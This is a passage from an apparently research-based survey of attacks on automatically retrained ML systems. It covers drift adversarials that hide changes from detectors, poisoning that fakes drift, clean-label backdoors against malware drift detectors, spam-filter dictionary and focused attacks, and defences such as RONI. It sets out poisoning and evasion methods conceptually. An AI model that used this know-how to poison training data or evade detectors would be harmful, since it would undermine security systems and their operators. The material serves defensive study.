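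The researchers tested five types of stream, each with 1,000 artificial samples, against five window designs. The recent window held 100 samples and the initial reference window held 100 or 150. The statistical test compared the observed difference between two windows with the differences after 2,500 random reshufflings of their samples. For each of the 25 combinations, they ran the experiment 500 times and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream.

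In 10 combinations, the detector found no drift. The 10th percentile of the smallest p-values was between 0.22 and 0.31 and the 90th between 0.39 and 0.65, far above the usual alarm threshold of 0.05. In the other 15, nearly all the p-values were close to zero, so the detector found the drift. The results matched the theory in all but one combination.

No stream in the test escaped all five designs, which supports the researchers' proposal to combine detectors. A combination misses a change only if every detector in it does. A detector with a sliding reference misses only repeating patterns, and one with a growing reference misses only streams that become constant. A repeating pattern that becomes constant must have been constant from the start, so in theory the two together miss nothing. In practice, each additional detector adds false alarms, and stricter thresholds to limit them would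 reduce sensitivity somewhat.

Hinder and colleagues also state that this attack does not work on block-based detectors, which look for any change within a single window instead of comparing the averages of two windows. The 500-run test did not include a block-based detector, so this claim rests on theory.

Other weaknesses come from how a detector measures difference rather than from the windows it compares. A detector that tests each feature separately misses a change in how features relate. For example, if large transfers moved from daytime to night and small ones moved the other way, the overall distributions of amounts and times could both stay the same. The researchers also consider it a flaw to detect drift from the model's error rate, because data can change without making the model less accurate.

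The same theory can help an operator ignore harmless changes. In data from a water network, one-day windows produced alarms at weekends, when demand changes, while one-week windows removed the weekly pattern and mainly detected a leak.

Hinder and colleagues built streams with drift that detectors miss, but they did not attack a running retraining system, train a model on the streams or measure any loss of accuracy. They warn that drift adversarials might be numerically unstable, so small errors in constructing the pattern could reveal it.

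### Poisoning that imitates or obscures drift

Korycki and Krawczyk studied the opposite problem, in which an attacker injects data that looks like a real change. They distinguish two types of poisoning:

- Single-sample poisoning corrupts individual samples, for example by changing their labels. The attacker needs little knowledge of the data and can spread the samples over many sources. At low rates, a filter for outliers may remove them.
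- Whole-concept poisoning injects a group of samples that form a consistent pattern, as a real new type of customer would. Outlier filters miss it, but the attacker has to know the real data well.

Both types of poisoning can slow or distort the model's adaptation to a real change. Whole-concept poisoning can also cause a false alarm, which makes the model adapt to a change that never happened. Where labels are scarce, either type may waste them, because the fake samples look new and so seem worth an expert's time. For example, the bank's investigators might spend their time reviewing transfers that the thief made.

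Single-sample poisoning seems able to cause false alarms, although Korycki and Krawczyk maintain that it does not. Suppose a two-class model is wrong 5% of the time and an attacker suddenly starts flipping 10% of the labels. The measured error rate becomes 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%, well above the 7% alarm level in the DDM example. Their claim is more plausible if the poisoning is sparse, or if it starts so early that the detector treats the higher error rate as normal.

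#### A detector built to resist poisoning

Their own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each sample's features and label. The detector averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 samples and fits a trend to these averages. If the trend up to one batch no longer helps to predict the next, the detector signals drift.

The network learns from the stream, so an attacker could poison the network too. Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. One limits how far extreme samples can change the network's weights, and the other models the noise in each input and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

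They compared it with five existing detectors, including EDDM, on six artificial and six real data streams of one million to 9.6 million samples. Every detector worked with the same type of classifier, a decision tree that learns continuously. In the single-sample attacks, they changed between 5% and 25% of the labels at random. In the whole-concept attacks, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial concepts of 250 samples each.

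The robust detector scored best on all 12 streams under both attacks. It also came first when only 5% to 30% of the samples had labels. The averages below cover the 12 fully labelled streams and include WSTD, the existing detector with the best average rank:

| Detector | Single-sample poisoning | Whole-concept poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| WSTD | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Robust detector | 0.82 | 0.75 |

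It is unclear what these scores measure. The paper defines them as the proportion of accuracy lost, (clean accuracy − poisoned accuracy) / clean accuracy, so lower scores should be better. But it ranks the highest scores as best, and its accuracy graphs also favour the robust detector, so the scores may instead be the proportion of accuracy kept. Korycki and Krawczyk (2024) amended the journal version in *Correction*, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

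When the researchers removed both protections, the neural network did only slightly better than the existing detectors. The limit on extreme samples helped more against single-sample poisoning, and the noise model helped more against poisoning with whole concepts. Both therefore seem useful, at least against these attacks. Neither attack was designed to defeat the robust detector, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

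Korycki and Krawczyk report that whole-concept poisoning eventually made the classifier worse than random guessing with every existing detector. The effect is surprisingly large, because 100 poisoned concepts of 250 samples each make up at most 2.5% of a stream. The paper measures the classifier's accuracy but does not count alarms, so the damage could have come from false alarms or from the classifier learning the poisoned samples directly.

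The robust detector also relies on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that a real change becomes steadily more common, while poisoning comes and goes and makes up a small part of the data. An attacker could make poisoning look more like a real change by slowly increasing the amount of poisoned data and never stopping.

### Poisoned network traffic and EDDM alarms

*Online AutoML*, the October 2026 study of networks of connected devices, counts drift alarms. AutoML is software that prepares data and chooses and configures models automatically. The researchers trained five continuously learning classifiers and poisoned 0%, 40% or 100% of the training samples. One attack flipped labels, and the other added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range without changing the labels. Of the three drift detectors monitoring the results, EDDM raised the most alarms.

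The table gives the results for models without any defence. Each cell lists the values at poisoning rates of 0%, 40% and 100%.

| Model | Accuracy, flipped labels | EDDM alarms, flipped labels | EDDM alarms, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 / 0.942 / 0.058 | 13 / 13 / 10 | 13 / 0 / 13 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 / 0.942 / 0.058 | 13 / 13 / 10 | 13 / 13 / 13 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 / 0.191 / 0.058 | 0 / 15 / 10 | 0 / 24 / 0 |
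| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 / 0.286 / 0.055 | 2 / 5 / 7 | 13 / 1 / 0 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 / 0.839 / 0.058 | 13 / 3 / 10 | 13 / 0 / 4 |

The Hoeffding Tree, a decision tree that learns one sample at a time, seems to always predict the larger of the two classes, which would explain why it appears unaffected when 40% of the labels are false. If the larger class makes up a share p of the samples, a model that always predicts it has an accuracy of p. Its precision, averaged over both classes and weighted by their size, is p², and its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, is 2p²/(1 + p). With p = 0.942, the precision is about 0.888 and the F1-score about 0.914, which match the study's results for the tree with and without poisoning.

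The tree had probably learned nothing that poisoning could damage. None of the five undefended models was more accurate on clean data than this constant answer. With all labels flipped, four of them had an accuracy of 0.058, as if they always predicted the smaller class.

The alarm counts fit the same explanation. Every model in the study whose scores matched always predicting the majority class produced 13 EDDM alarms, and every model whose scores matched always predicting the minority class produced 10. A model that always gives the same answer is wrong whenever the other class appears, so its alarms would depend on the order of the traffic, regardless of what the poisoning had done.

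The remaining counts show no consistent effect either. With flipped labels, alarms for Leveraging Bagging rose from 0 to 15 at 40% poisoning, while those for Adaptive Random Forest fell from 13 to 3. Streaming Random Patches gave 2 alarms in one unpoisoned test and 13 in the other, so some differences in the table were not caused by an attack. The researchers leave repeated runs and statistical significance tests to future work.

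#### A defence that fails on clean data

The study also tests adversarial training, which adds extra samples made with the same attack to each training batch. With all labels flipped, this defence raised the accuracy of Streaming Random Patches from 0.055 to 0.906, but the defended model's accuracy on clean data was only 0.112. Three other defended models also did badly on clean data in the label-flip tests, with accuracies of 0.058, 0.123 and 0.429. The fifth, the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, again had the same scores as a model that always predicts the majority class.

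This is probably because the defence flips labels that the attacker may already have flipped. With two classes, a second flip restores the correct label. The extra samples are therefore correctly labelled if the attacker has flipped every label, but wrongly labelled if there is no attack. An operator would have to know that an attack was under way before turning the defence on.

The defence did less harm in the noise tests, where the labels stayed correct. With every sample noisy, Leveraging Bagging reached an accuracy of 0.936 with the defence and 0.942 without it. Undefended Adaptive Random Forest was more accurate with 40% noise (0.981) than on clean data (0.942). These results do not establish that the noise was a serious attack or that the defence was needed.

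The lack of overlap between alarms and flipped samples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the alarms probably came from different data. When the attacker flipped every training label, any alarm raised on the training data would have matched a flipped sample. In one noise test, only one of 24 alarms matched a noisy sample. If the alarms had been raised on data in which 40% of samples were noisy, chance alone would have produced about ten matches.

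### What alarm errors do to automatic retraining

None of these studies measured how a manipulated alarm affects the decision to promote a model, so the effects on a complete pipeline are inferred from how its stages work.

After a false drift alarm, a promotion gate that tests challenger models on clean data may still reject a bad one. If the alarm triggers replacement directly, without a gate, the bad challenger goes into service immediately.

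The attacker's influence also grows if the system retrains only on samples saved since the warning. The hypothetical bank processes about 41,700 transfers an hour. If the thief made all 200 of their daily transfers in one hour and the bank trained on that hour alone, the thief's share of the training data would rise from 0.02% to about 0.5%. That is still small but could matter for a rare type of transfer.

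After a missed alarm, no challenger reaches the promotion gate, so the gate cannot help. With a sliding reference window, the changed traffic soon becomes part of the reference, and later comparisons treat it as normal. A bank that also retrained every Monday would limit the delay in retraining to a week, provided the new training data was sound.

False alarms may also cause real ones to be missed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* describes alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore or disable alarms that come too often. An attacker could try to cause it deliberately. An attacker could also exploit a compulsory pause between training runs, which stops duplicate alarms from starting duplicate runs. If the attacker set off a false alarm just before a real change, the pipeline would not respond to the real alarm until the pause ended.

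## A malware classifier that learns from samples flagged as drifting

Companies that detect malware often need to know which files are unusual, because they receive far more than their analysts can examine. A window-based detector can show that traffic has changed, but not which samples are responsible. A sample-level drift detector scores each file by how much it differs from the training data. Analysts inspect the highest-scoring files, which then join the next training set. An attacker may therefore want to make malware look ordinary so that analysts don't inspect it, and to make poisoned files look unusual so that they are added to the training set.

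### How flagged files become training data

Malware changes quickly because its developers test it against detection tools. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models, describes developers who submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and revise the code until nothing detects it.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) examines when to retrain. Its 400 experiments compare never retraining, retraining periodically and retraining only when a detector finds drift. The operator also has to decide which new files to label. The predominant method is active learning, in which experts periodically label new files and the operator retrains on them. *Trident* describes it as effective but slow and expensive, so operators have good reason to choose the files carefully.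 With a drift detector, the loop runs as follows:

1. The champion classifies each new file as malware or benign.
2. The drift detector scores each file.
3. Analysts inspect as many of the highest-scoring files as they have time for and block any malware they find.
4. The operator adds high-scoring files to the training set with their correct labels, then retrains the classifier and the detector.

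A high drift score makes malware more likely to be caught, since an analyst will probably recognise it even if the classifier did not. But an attacker who wants to poison the training set needs a high score, because files that look ordinary are never added to it. The poison can be a harmless program with a few unusual features, which an analyst will correctly label benign.

Mingyue Yang, David Lie and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto attacked the classifier and the drift detector together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, published in August 2026. They knew of no earlier attack on a malware drift detector. They tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent.

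### How CADE and Transcendent score a file

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that uses an autoencoder, as the industrial-plant detector did. The autoencoder compresses each file into a short list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained to place files of the same class close together and the two classes far apart, while keeping enough detail to reconstruct each file's features.

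CADE then finds the centre of each class, which is the average embedding of its training files. The Toronto researchers give the score of a new file for one class as

anomaly score = |distance to centre − median distance| / (b × median distance)

where the median is over the training files in that class and b is a fixed constant. Suppose b is 1 and the median distance is 0.2 for benign files and 0.3 for malware. A file that lies 1.0 from the benign centre and 2.1 from the malware centre scores 4 for the benign class and 6 for malware. CADE takes the lower value, 4, as the file's drift score. A file scores high only if it is unlike both classes, so new malware that resembles old malware does not count as drifting.

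Transcendent, which Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed as a cheaper version of an earlier detector, compares a file with individual training files. For each class it calculates a p-value, the share of that class's training files that are at least as unusual as the new one. It then combines two quantities:

- Credibility is the p-value for the class the classifier predicted. It is low if the file looks unlike that class.
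- Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. It is low if the file also resembles another class.

If a file's p-values are 0.32 for benign and 0.08 for malware, and the classifier calls it benign, its credibility is 0.32 and its confidence is 0.92. The Toronto researchers multiply the two to get 0.29, and treat the files with the lowest products as the most drifted. A file with p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 resembles neither class and has a product of 0.02, while a file with 0.6 for both resembles both classes and has a product of 0.24.

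Barbero and colleagues set a threshold for each class and quarantine any file that falls below it until an expert analyses it. They tested the method on malware data from 2014 to 2019. The Toronto researchers instead rank the files and inspect a fixed number, so whether a file is inspected depends partly on how unusual the others are.

Transcendent can use various measures of how unusual a file is. The Toronto experiments use distance from a boundary between the two classes, and a file counts as more typical of a class the farther it lies on that class's side. If an attacker gives a file so many benign features that it lies well beyond any real benign program, CADE flags it because it is far from the benign centre, but Transcendent may pass it because it is far from the boundary on the benign side.

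CADE's autoencoder is also separate from the classifier. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises this design because the detector can miss patterns that the classifier relies on. The two models can then differ in which files they treat as unusual, and an attacker has to fool both.

### An attack on the classifier and detector together

The Toronto researchers used two collections of real software, Bodmas for Windows and Androzoo for Android:

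| | Bodmas | Androzoo |
|---|---|---|
| Period of initial training files | January 2007 to September 2019 | January to December 2019 |
| Initial training files, malware / benign | 4,741 / 17,565 | 4,542 / 40,947 |
| Month of new files | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| New files, malware / benign | 2,494 / 3,718 | 406 / 3,697 |

They left a month between the two periods to allow for retraining. In most tests the analysts inspect 500 files, which is 8% of the new Bodmas files and 12% of the new Androzoo files.

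The attacker cannot see the operator's models but knows 10% of the malware and 10% of the benign files in the initial training set. The poisoning attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a substitute for the operator's classifier or for the autoencoder.
2. Using the substitute, the attacker computes a single pattern of feature changes that makes malware in general look benign. The substitute classifier yields a pattern that pushes malware across the decision boundary, while the substitute autoencoder yields one that pulls malware towards the benign centre.
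3. The attacker adds the pattern to the known benign files and submits them. The operator labels them correctly and retrains on the most drifted ones.
4. The attacker adds the same pattern to malware, which the retrained models may now accept.

This is a clean-label backdoor. The pattern has to look unusual at first to get the poisoned files selected, but after retraining it should look like an ordinary property of benign software.

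The attacker may add to a file but not remove anything, because removal could stop the program from working. Adding unused space to the end of a Windows file, for example, changes the file's features but not what the program does. Only 17 of the 2,381 Bodmas features can be changed safely. Androzoo has 16,978 features, each either present or absent, and the attacker adds up to 500 of them.

An altered malware file counts as a success only if the classifier labels it benign and the detector does not select it as one of the 500 files for inspection. The researchers averaged results over 30 runs. They tested the pattern on all the malware in the initial training set and report similar results on newer malware.

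Fooling the classifier alone was easy and often did not require poisoning. The researchers used the same pattern with and without poisoned training data, so the results are directly comparable. The table shows how often the classifier accepted malware carrying a pattern computed with the substitute classifier. The poisoned models learned from 1,000 poison samples for Bodmas and 4,000 for Androzoo.

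| Limit on the pattern | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, size 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Bodmas, size 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With large changes, the pattern worked even without poisoning, so the near-perfect results in the poisoned tests are weak evidence that the classifier had learned a backdoor.

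Against CADE, larger patterns could be less likely to fool both models, because extreme feature values looked unlike anything in the training data. With Transcendent built on an autoencoder, large patterns from the substitute classifier worked better than those from the substitute autoencoders, because the classifier's patterns pushed malware far from the boundary. On Bodmas, Transcendent was much easier to evade when the researchers built it on the classifier's own internal representation, because training had not forced the two classes apart in that representation.

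### Why more poison can lower success

The Toronto researchers found that adding more poison could make the combined attack less successful against CADE and against Transcendent built on an autoencoder, although one would normally expect more poison to strengthen a backdoor.

They attribute this to the autoencoder's two goals. To keep the classes apart, it should place the poisoned benign files near the benign centre. To reconstruct the files, it must also keep them distinguishable from one another, and space near the centre is limited. As the number of poisoned files grows, the autoencoder moves files with the pattern further out, including malware, which the detector is then more likely to flag.

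The effect should be strongest when the embedding is small. The researchers compared an autoencoder that compresses each file to eight numbers with one that keeps 128. The table gives the average distance between malware carrying the pattern and the benign centre on Bodmas, when the attacker's substitute was the smaller autoencoder:

| Poison samples | Distance with 8 numbers | Distance with 128 numbers |
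|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.631 |
| 250 | 1.68 | 0.718 |
| 500 | 1.90 | 0.703 |
| 1,000 | 2.33 | 0.592 |

The distance doubled in the small embedding and ended slightly lower in the large one, which fits the explanation. Other results fit it less well. When the attacker used a substitute classifier instead, the distance in the small embedding hardly changed, from 1.77 to 1.67. On Androzoo, the pattern from the smaller autoencoder also drifted outwards in the large embedding, from 1.72 to 2.39. The researchers note that Androzoo has more files and features, which could fill even a large embedding. Limited room is therefore a plausible cause, but its effect depends on the data and on how the attacker computes the pattern.

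An operator could not rely on this effect as a defence, because an attacker who knew about it could send fewer poisoned samples. On Bodmas, 100 were enough for the classifier to accept at least 87% of the altered malware.

The experiment also makes poisoning easier than it would be in practice. To isolate the effect of poison, the researchers add only the attacker's files to the training set. They choose the files with the most drift without ranking them against genuine new software, so it is unclear how many would reach the top 500 in a normal month.

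In the tests that add the most poison, the ranking excludes very few files. The largest test adds 4,000 of the roughly 4,100 benign Androzoo files the attacker knows of. An operator who added only the 500 files inspected each month would need eight months to add 4,000, even if all of them were poison.

The experiment has no promotion gate either, so the retrained models replace the old ones without a test. The paper reports how often the attack succeeds but not how accurate the poisoned classifier is on ordinary files. A gate might reject some of these retrained models, although a backdoor can leave test accuracy intact.

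### Shared repositories as a source of poison

The attacker needs a way to get files to the operator. The Toronto researchers assume that the operator trains on recent files from shared threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can upload files. The operator receives too many files to notice subtle changes in each one. A single upload could also reach several companies that use the same platform.

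MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public database of attacks on AI systems run by a US research organisation, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples of it to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee's researchers concluded that the person had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of one original file. Many of the variants would not run, but several antivirus companies began classifying them as part of the ransomware family anyway.

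MITRE classifies the case, AML.CS0002, as a real incident rather than a research exercise. If McAfee's account is accurate, an outsider could flood a shared repository with artificial variants and security companies would label them as malware. MITRE goes further and says that the variants poisoned the training data for models that identify this ransomware. But its entry does not name an affected model, report any loss of accuracy, or establish that a company retrained on the files and deployed the result. It lists the attacker as unknown, gives no motive and cites no published report. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database of AI failures, repeats MITRE's description and credits McAfee, so it is not independent confirmation.

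A classifier that learned to associate broken files with ransomware might raise more false alarms, whereas the Toronto backdoor makes a classifier miss malware.

Shared platforms can supply labels as well as files. In an experiment described below, researchers labelled Android apps as benign if no antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged them and as malicious if at least four did. With such a rule, nobody has to inspect the files, but malware that evades every scanner enters the training set labelled as benign.

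*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models a similar risk by using an independent classifier to label altered malware before adding it to the training data. Whether these files help or harm the next model depends on the share that the classifier mislabels as benign. If it mislabels none, the files act as a defence by training the model to recognise altered malware. If it mislabels all of them, every new file poisons the training data.

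### Malware that leaves little drift signal

An attacker who only wants to get malware past the current model does not need to poison anything, but still has to avoid the drift detector. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested whether malware could evade a classifier without causing measurable drift. They changed the features of Bodmas malware to make it look benign, and in some tests added a penalty for moving away from the original features. The penalties included straight-line distance and two statistical measures, KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

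They then compared the classifier's outputs for the original and altered malware. One measure was the population stability index (PSI). By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is large. The table shows some of the results. The limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any feature, in standard deviations.

| Penalty | Limit | Malware accepted as benign | Average PSI |
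|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.103 |
| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| KL divergence | 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.076 |
| MMD | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.299 |
| MMD | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.333 |

No setting in the table combined a high success rate with negligible drift. The straight-line penalty kept drift low mainly by preventing the attack from working. The classifier was slightly more than 95% accurate on unaltered files, so it may have missed most of the 3% that got through even before they were altered.

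The MMD penalty made attacks easier to detect at a very small limit of 0.0005, but at larger limits it gave the attacker a better trade-off between malware let through and drift. With a limit of 0.2, the penalised attack let through more malware and caused less drift than the unpenalised attack did at 0.1. Acharya and Zhang conclude more generally that the penalty made attacks easier to detect.

These results may make the attack look both easier to carry out and easier to detect than it would be. The attacker knows the classifier completely and can raise or lower all 2,381 features, whereas the Toronto attacker could only increase 17 of them. Acharya and Zhang changed lists of numbers, so the altered features may not correspond to working programs. They also compared a set of malware with the same set after altering every file. If an attacker supplied only a small share of an operator's files,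 the ordinary files would dilute the shift. However, they measured drift only across groups of files and did not test a detector such as CADE, which might flag the altered files individually.

### Separating drift from poison before retraining

Inspecting drifting files removes recognisable malware but not harmless files that carry a backdoor pattern. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test to distinguish poisoned samples from genuine drift. The test relies on the fact that a backdoored model's decision about a poisoned sample depends heavily on the attacker's pattern.

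The test replaces some of a sample's most important features with values from a randomly chosen sample of another class and records the model's raw malware score. It repeats this many times and with more and more features replaced. If the changes destroy the pattern, the model's decision should flip and the score should change sharply. For example, a move from −4 to 5 is a 225% change. The researchers expected a smaller change for samples that had genuinely drifted and the smallest for familiar samples.

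They first tested the method on network traffic from four ordinary applications and four botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They poisoned 5% of the benign training samples and left one application or botnet out of training to represent drift. When Gmail was left out and the test replaced 100 features, the average changes were:

- about 225% for poisoned samples
- about 150% for Gmail
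- between 25% and 75% for familiar traffic.

When the botnet Tinba was left out, the test still picked out poisoned samples but could not distinguish Tinba from familiar traffic. This failure matters less here because the operator mainly wants to exclude poisoned samples.

Choosing the threshold is harder. Across the poisoned models, a threshold of 140% to 160% best balanced detecting poison with keeping clean samples. Gmail's average fell within that range, so at the same noise level the filter could reject many of the new samples the model needs to learn from.

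Existing tools did worse. DUBIOUS, an earlier method by two members of the team, detects poison but does not account for drift. It caught 96% of the poisoned traffic, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly because it rejected benign samples. On the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, its error rate rose to 72%.

The second test used 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, with rare malware families left out to represent drift. Poisoned apps again showed the largest change and drifting apps the second largest. In CADE's embedding, both kinds were scattered among the familiar apps, so distance from a class centre could not separate them reliably. An operator who retrains on whatever CADE flags could therefore train on poisoned apps as well as drifting ones, though this does not mean CADE fails at its own task in general.

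Yudin and colleagues call their results preliminary. They did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so they did not measure whether the filter would protect the next model. They also assumed that the current model already contained the backdoor. A clean model has no special response to the attacker's pattern, so the test would probably miss the first batch of poisoned files, which plants the backdoor.

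## A spam filter that tests each message before learning from it

Yudin and colleagues judge a suspicious sample by how the current model reacts to it. A more direct test is to train a model on the sample and see whether the model gets worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed this test in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) as a defence for SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. They also showed that an outsider could ruin the filter just by sending it spam. Nelson's thesis repeats the work with larger experiments.

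### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. It splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers, and records whether each token occurs. Every token gets a raw score:

raw score = spam rate / (spam rate + legitimate rate)

The spam rate is the share of spam training emails that contain the token, and the legitimate rate is the same share for legitimate emails. A token found only in spam has a raw score of 1, even if it has occurred only once. One occurrence is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare tokens towards 0.5. With the default settings, the score of a token that occurs in n training emails is

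token score = (0.5 + n × raw score) / (1 + n)

SpamBayes classifies a new email using up to 150 of the email's tokens, choosing those with scores farthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines these scores into a message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling independent tests. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. The researchers consider a legitimate email marked unsure nearly as bad as one marked spam, because the filter helps people little if they have to search a folder of doubtful messages.

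In the paper's scenario, an organisation trains one filter on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week. There is no promotion gate to check each retrained filter before it is deployed.

### Spam that makes ordinary words look suspicious

The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but cannot choose the headers, and the organisation always labels the attacker's emails as spam. The labels are correct, so this is clean-label poisoning. It still does damage because SpamBayes counts every word in a spam email as evidence of spam, including words the attacker has copied from ordinary correspondence.

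Suppose the training set contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the attacker sends 100 emails that all contain the two words below.

| Word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare: in 1 legitimate email and no spam | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Common: in 1,000 legitimate emails and 200 spam | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The common word's score hardly changes, while the rare word becomes strong evidence of spam. The rare word's new score is also so far from 0.5 that SpamBayes is likely to select the word when classifying an email that contains it.

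In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The aim is to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that users turn it off and see the attacker's advertisements. Nelson tested the attack on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. He added 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, and measured how much legitimate mail the filter then marked as spam or unsure:

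| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent in Usenet discussion groups | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent in Usenet discussion groups | 19% |
| 98,568 from an English dictionary | 18% |

The Usenet lists were more effective because they include slang and common misspellings. The shorter one did about as much damage as the English dictionary while using a quarter as many words.

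When emails containing the English dictionary made up 2% of the training set, they had seven times as many tokens as all the original mail. A limit of 5,000 tokens would exclude them while blocking fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails. However, the collection's editors had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer. The attacker could also split the dictionary into shorter emails and send more of them.

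The focused attack aims to block one particular email. For instance, a company competing for a contract might try to keep the customer from seeing a rival's bid. It would send the customer spam containing words it expects in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. These emails can be of ordinary length, which makes them harder to notice.

In Nelson's later tests of the focused attack, SpamBayes marked the target email as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time when the attacker knew half of its tokens and supplied 1% of the training set. Nelson and colleagues had found a much weaker effect in 2008, when adding 100 attack emails to 5,000 others blocked the target only 32% of the time. The later tests used only targets with more than 100 tokens, and the attacker knew a fixed share of the tokens instead of guessing each one with a given probability. Nelson considers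 the later results more accurate. The attack may therefore be less reliable against very short emails.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Both attacks work only if the organisation trains on the attacker's emails. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tries to remove harmful emails before training. It starts with a set of labelled emails that the organisation already trusts and tests each new candidate separately. In Nelson's version, the trusted set holds about 1,000 emails and the test runs as follows:

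1. Set aside 50 trusted emails for calibration. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets at random, each with 100 emails for training and 100 for a quiz.
2. Train a filter on each training set, then train another on the same set plus the candidate.
3. Compare how many legitimate and how many spam emails the two filters classify correctly in the quiz, and average each change over the three pairs.
4. Do the same for every calibration email to find out how much a normal email changes the results.
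5. Reject the candidate if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

The test is sensitive because the training sets are small. One candidate email added to 100 others makes up about 1% of the set, the same share as all the attack emails combined in the experiments above.

Suppose each quiz contains 50 legitimate emails, and the calibration emails change the number of correct answers by a median of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. RONI then rejects any candidate that reduces the number of correct answers by more than 1.5 on average.

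| Candidate | Legitimate emails correct in the three quizzes | Average change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47, 48, 46 | | |
| Ordinary spam | 47, 47, 46 | −0.3 | Keep |
| Dictionary email | 40, 42, 38 | −7 | Reject |
| Focused email | 47, 48, 46 | 0 | Keep |

The focused email passes because the rival's bid is not in any of the quizzes. It may not even exist yet.

The first test of RONI, in 2008, used training sets of only 20 emails. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correct classifications by at least 6.8 on average, and each ordinary spam email by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two perfectly. In Nelson's larger test, RONI again rejected every dictionary email. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter classified correctly when attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000.

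| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet dictionary | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 95% |

RONI was much less effective against the focused attack. It removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target email's tokens and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The next table shows how often the filter still classified the target email as legitimate.

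| Share of target's tokens known | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

An attacker who knew the whole email could therefore still block it about four times out of five. A promotion gate would have the same weakness, because one misclassified bid hardly affects a challenger's accuracy on a large test set.

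### What RONI costs

Even without an attack, RONI rejected about 3% of the emails. The filter then recognised slightly less legitimate mail, but it caught 87% of spam instead of 80%. Nelson suggests that some ordinary emails confuse the filter more than they help it, perhaps because they resemble attack emails.

He also warns that RONI may slow learning. A new type of spam can look more like legitimate mail than like older spam, so training on it may lower the filter's accuracy on a quiz drawn from older mail. RONI would then reject the examples the filter most needs, which would help a spammer with a new style of message even if the spammer had not poisoned any training data.

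RONI also needs a lot of computation. With three training sets, testing 1,000 candidates means training 3,000 filters, besides those for comparison and calibration. SpamBayes can add an email by updating its token counts, so each of these runs is short. Training a neural network would take far more computation. If the hypothetical bank tested each of its million daily transfers this way, it would train three million models a day. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for using samples inefficiently. It adds that RONI's designers did not specify how to choose the subsets of data for the test, although the choice affects which points the test finds.

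Checking the trusted emails also takes work, because a person has to do it. An organisation with plenty of trusted emails could train on those alone, at least until they became out of date.

### Moving the thresholds instead

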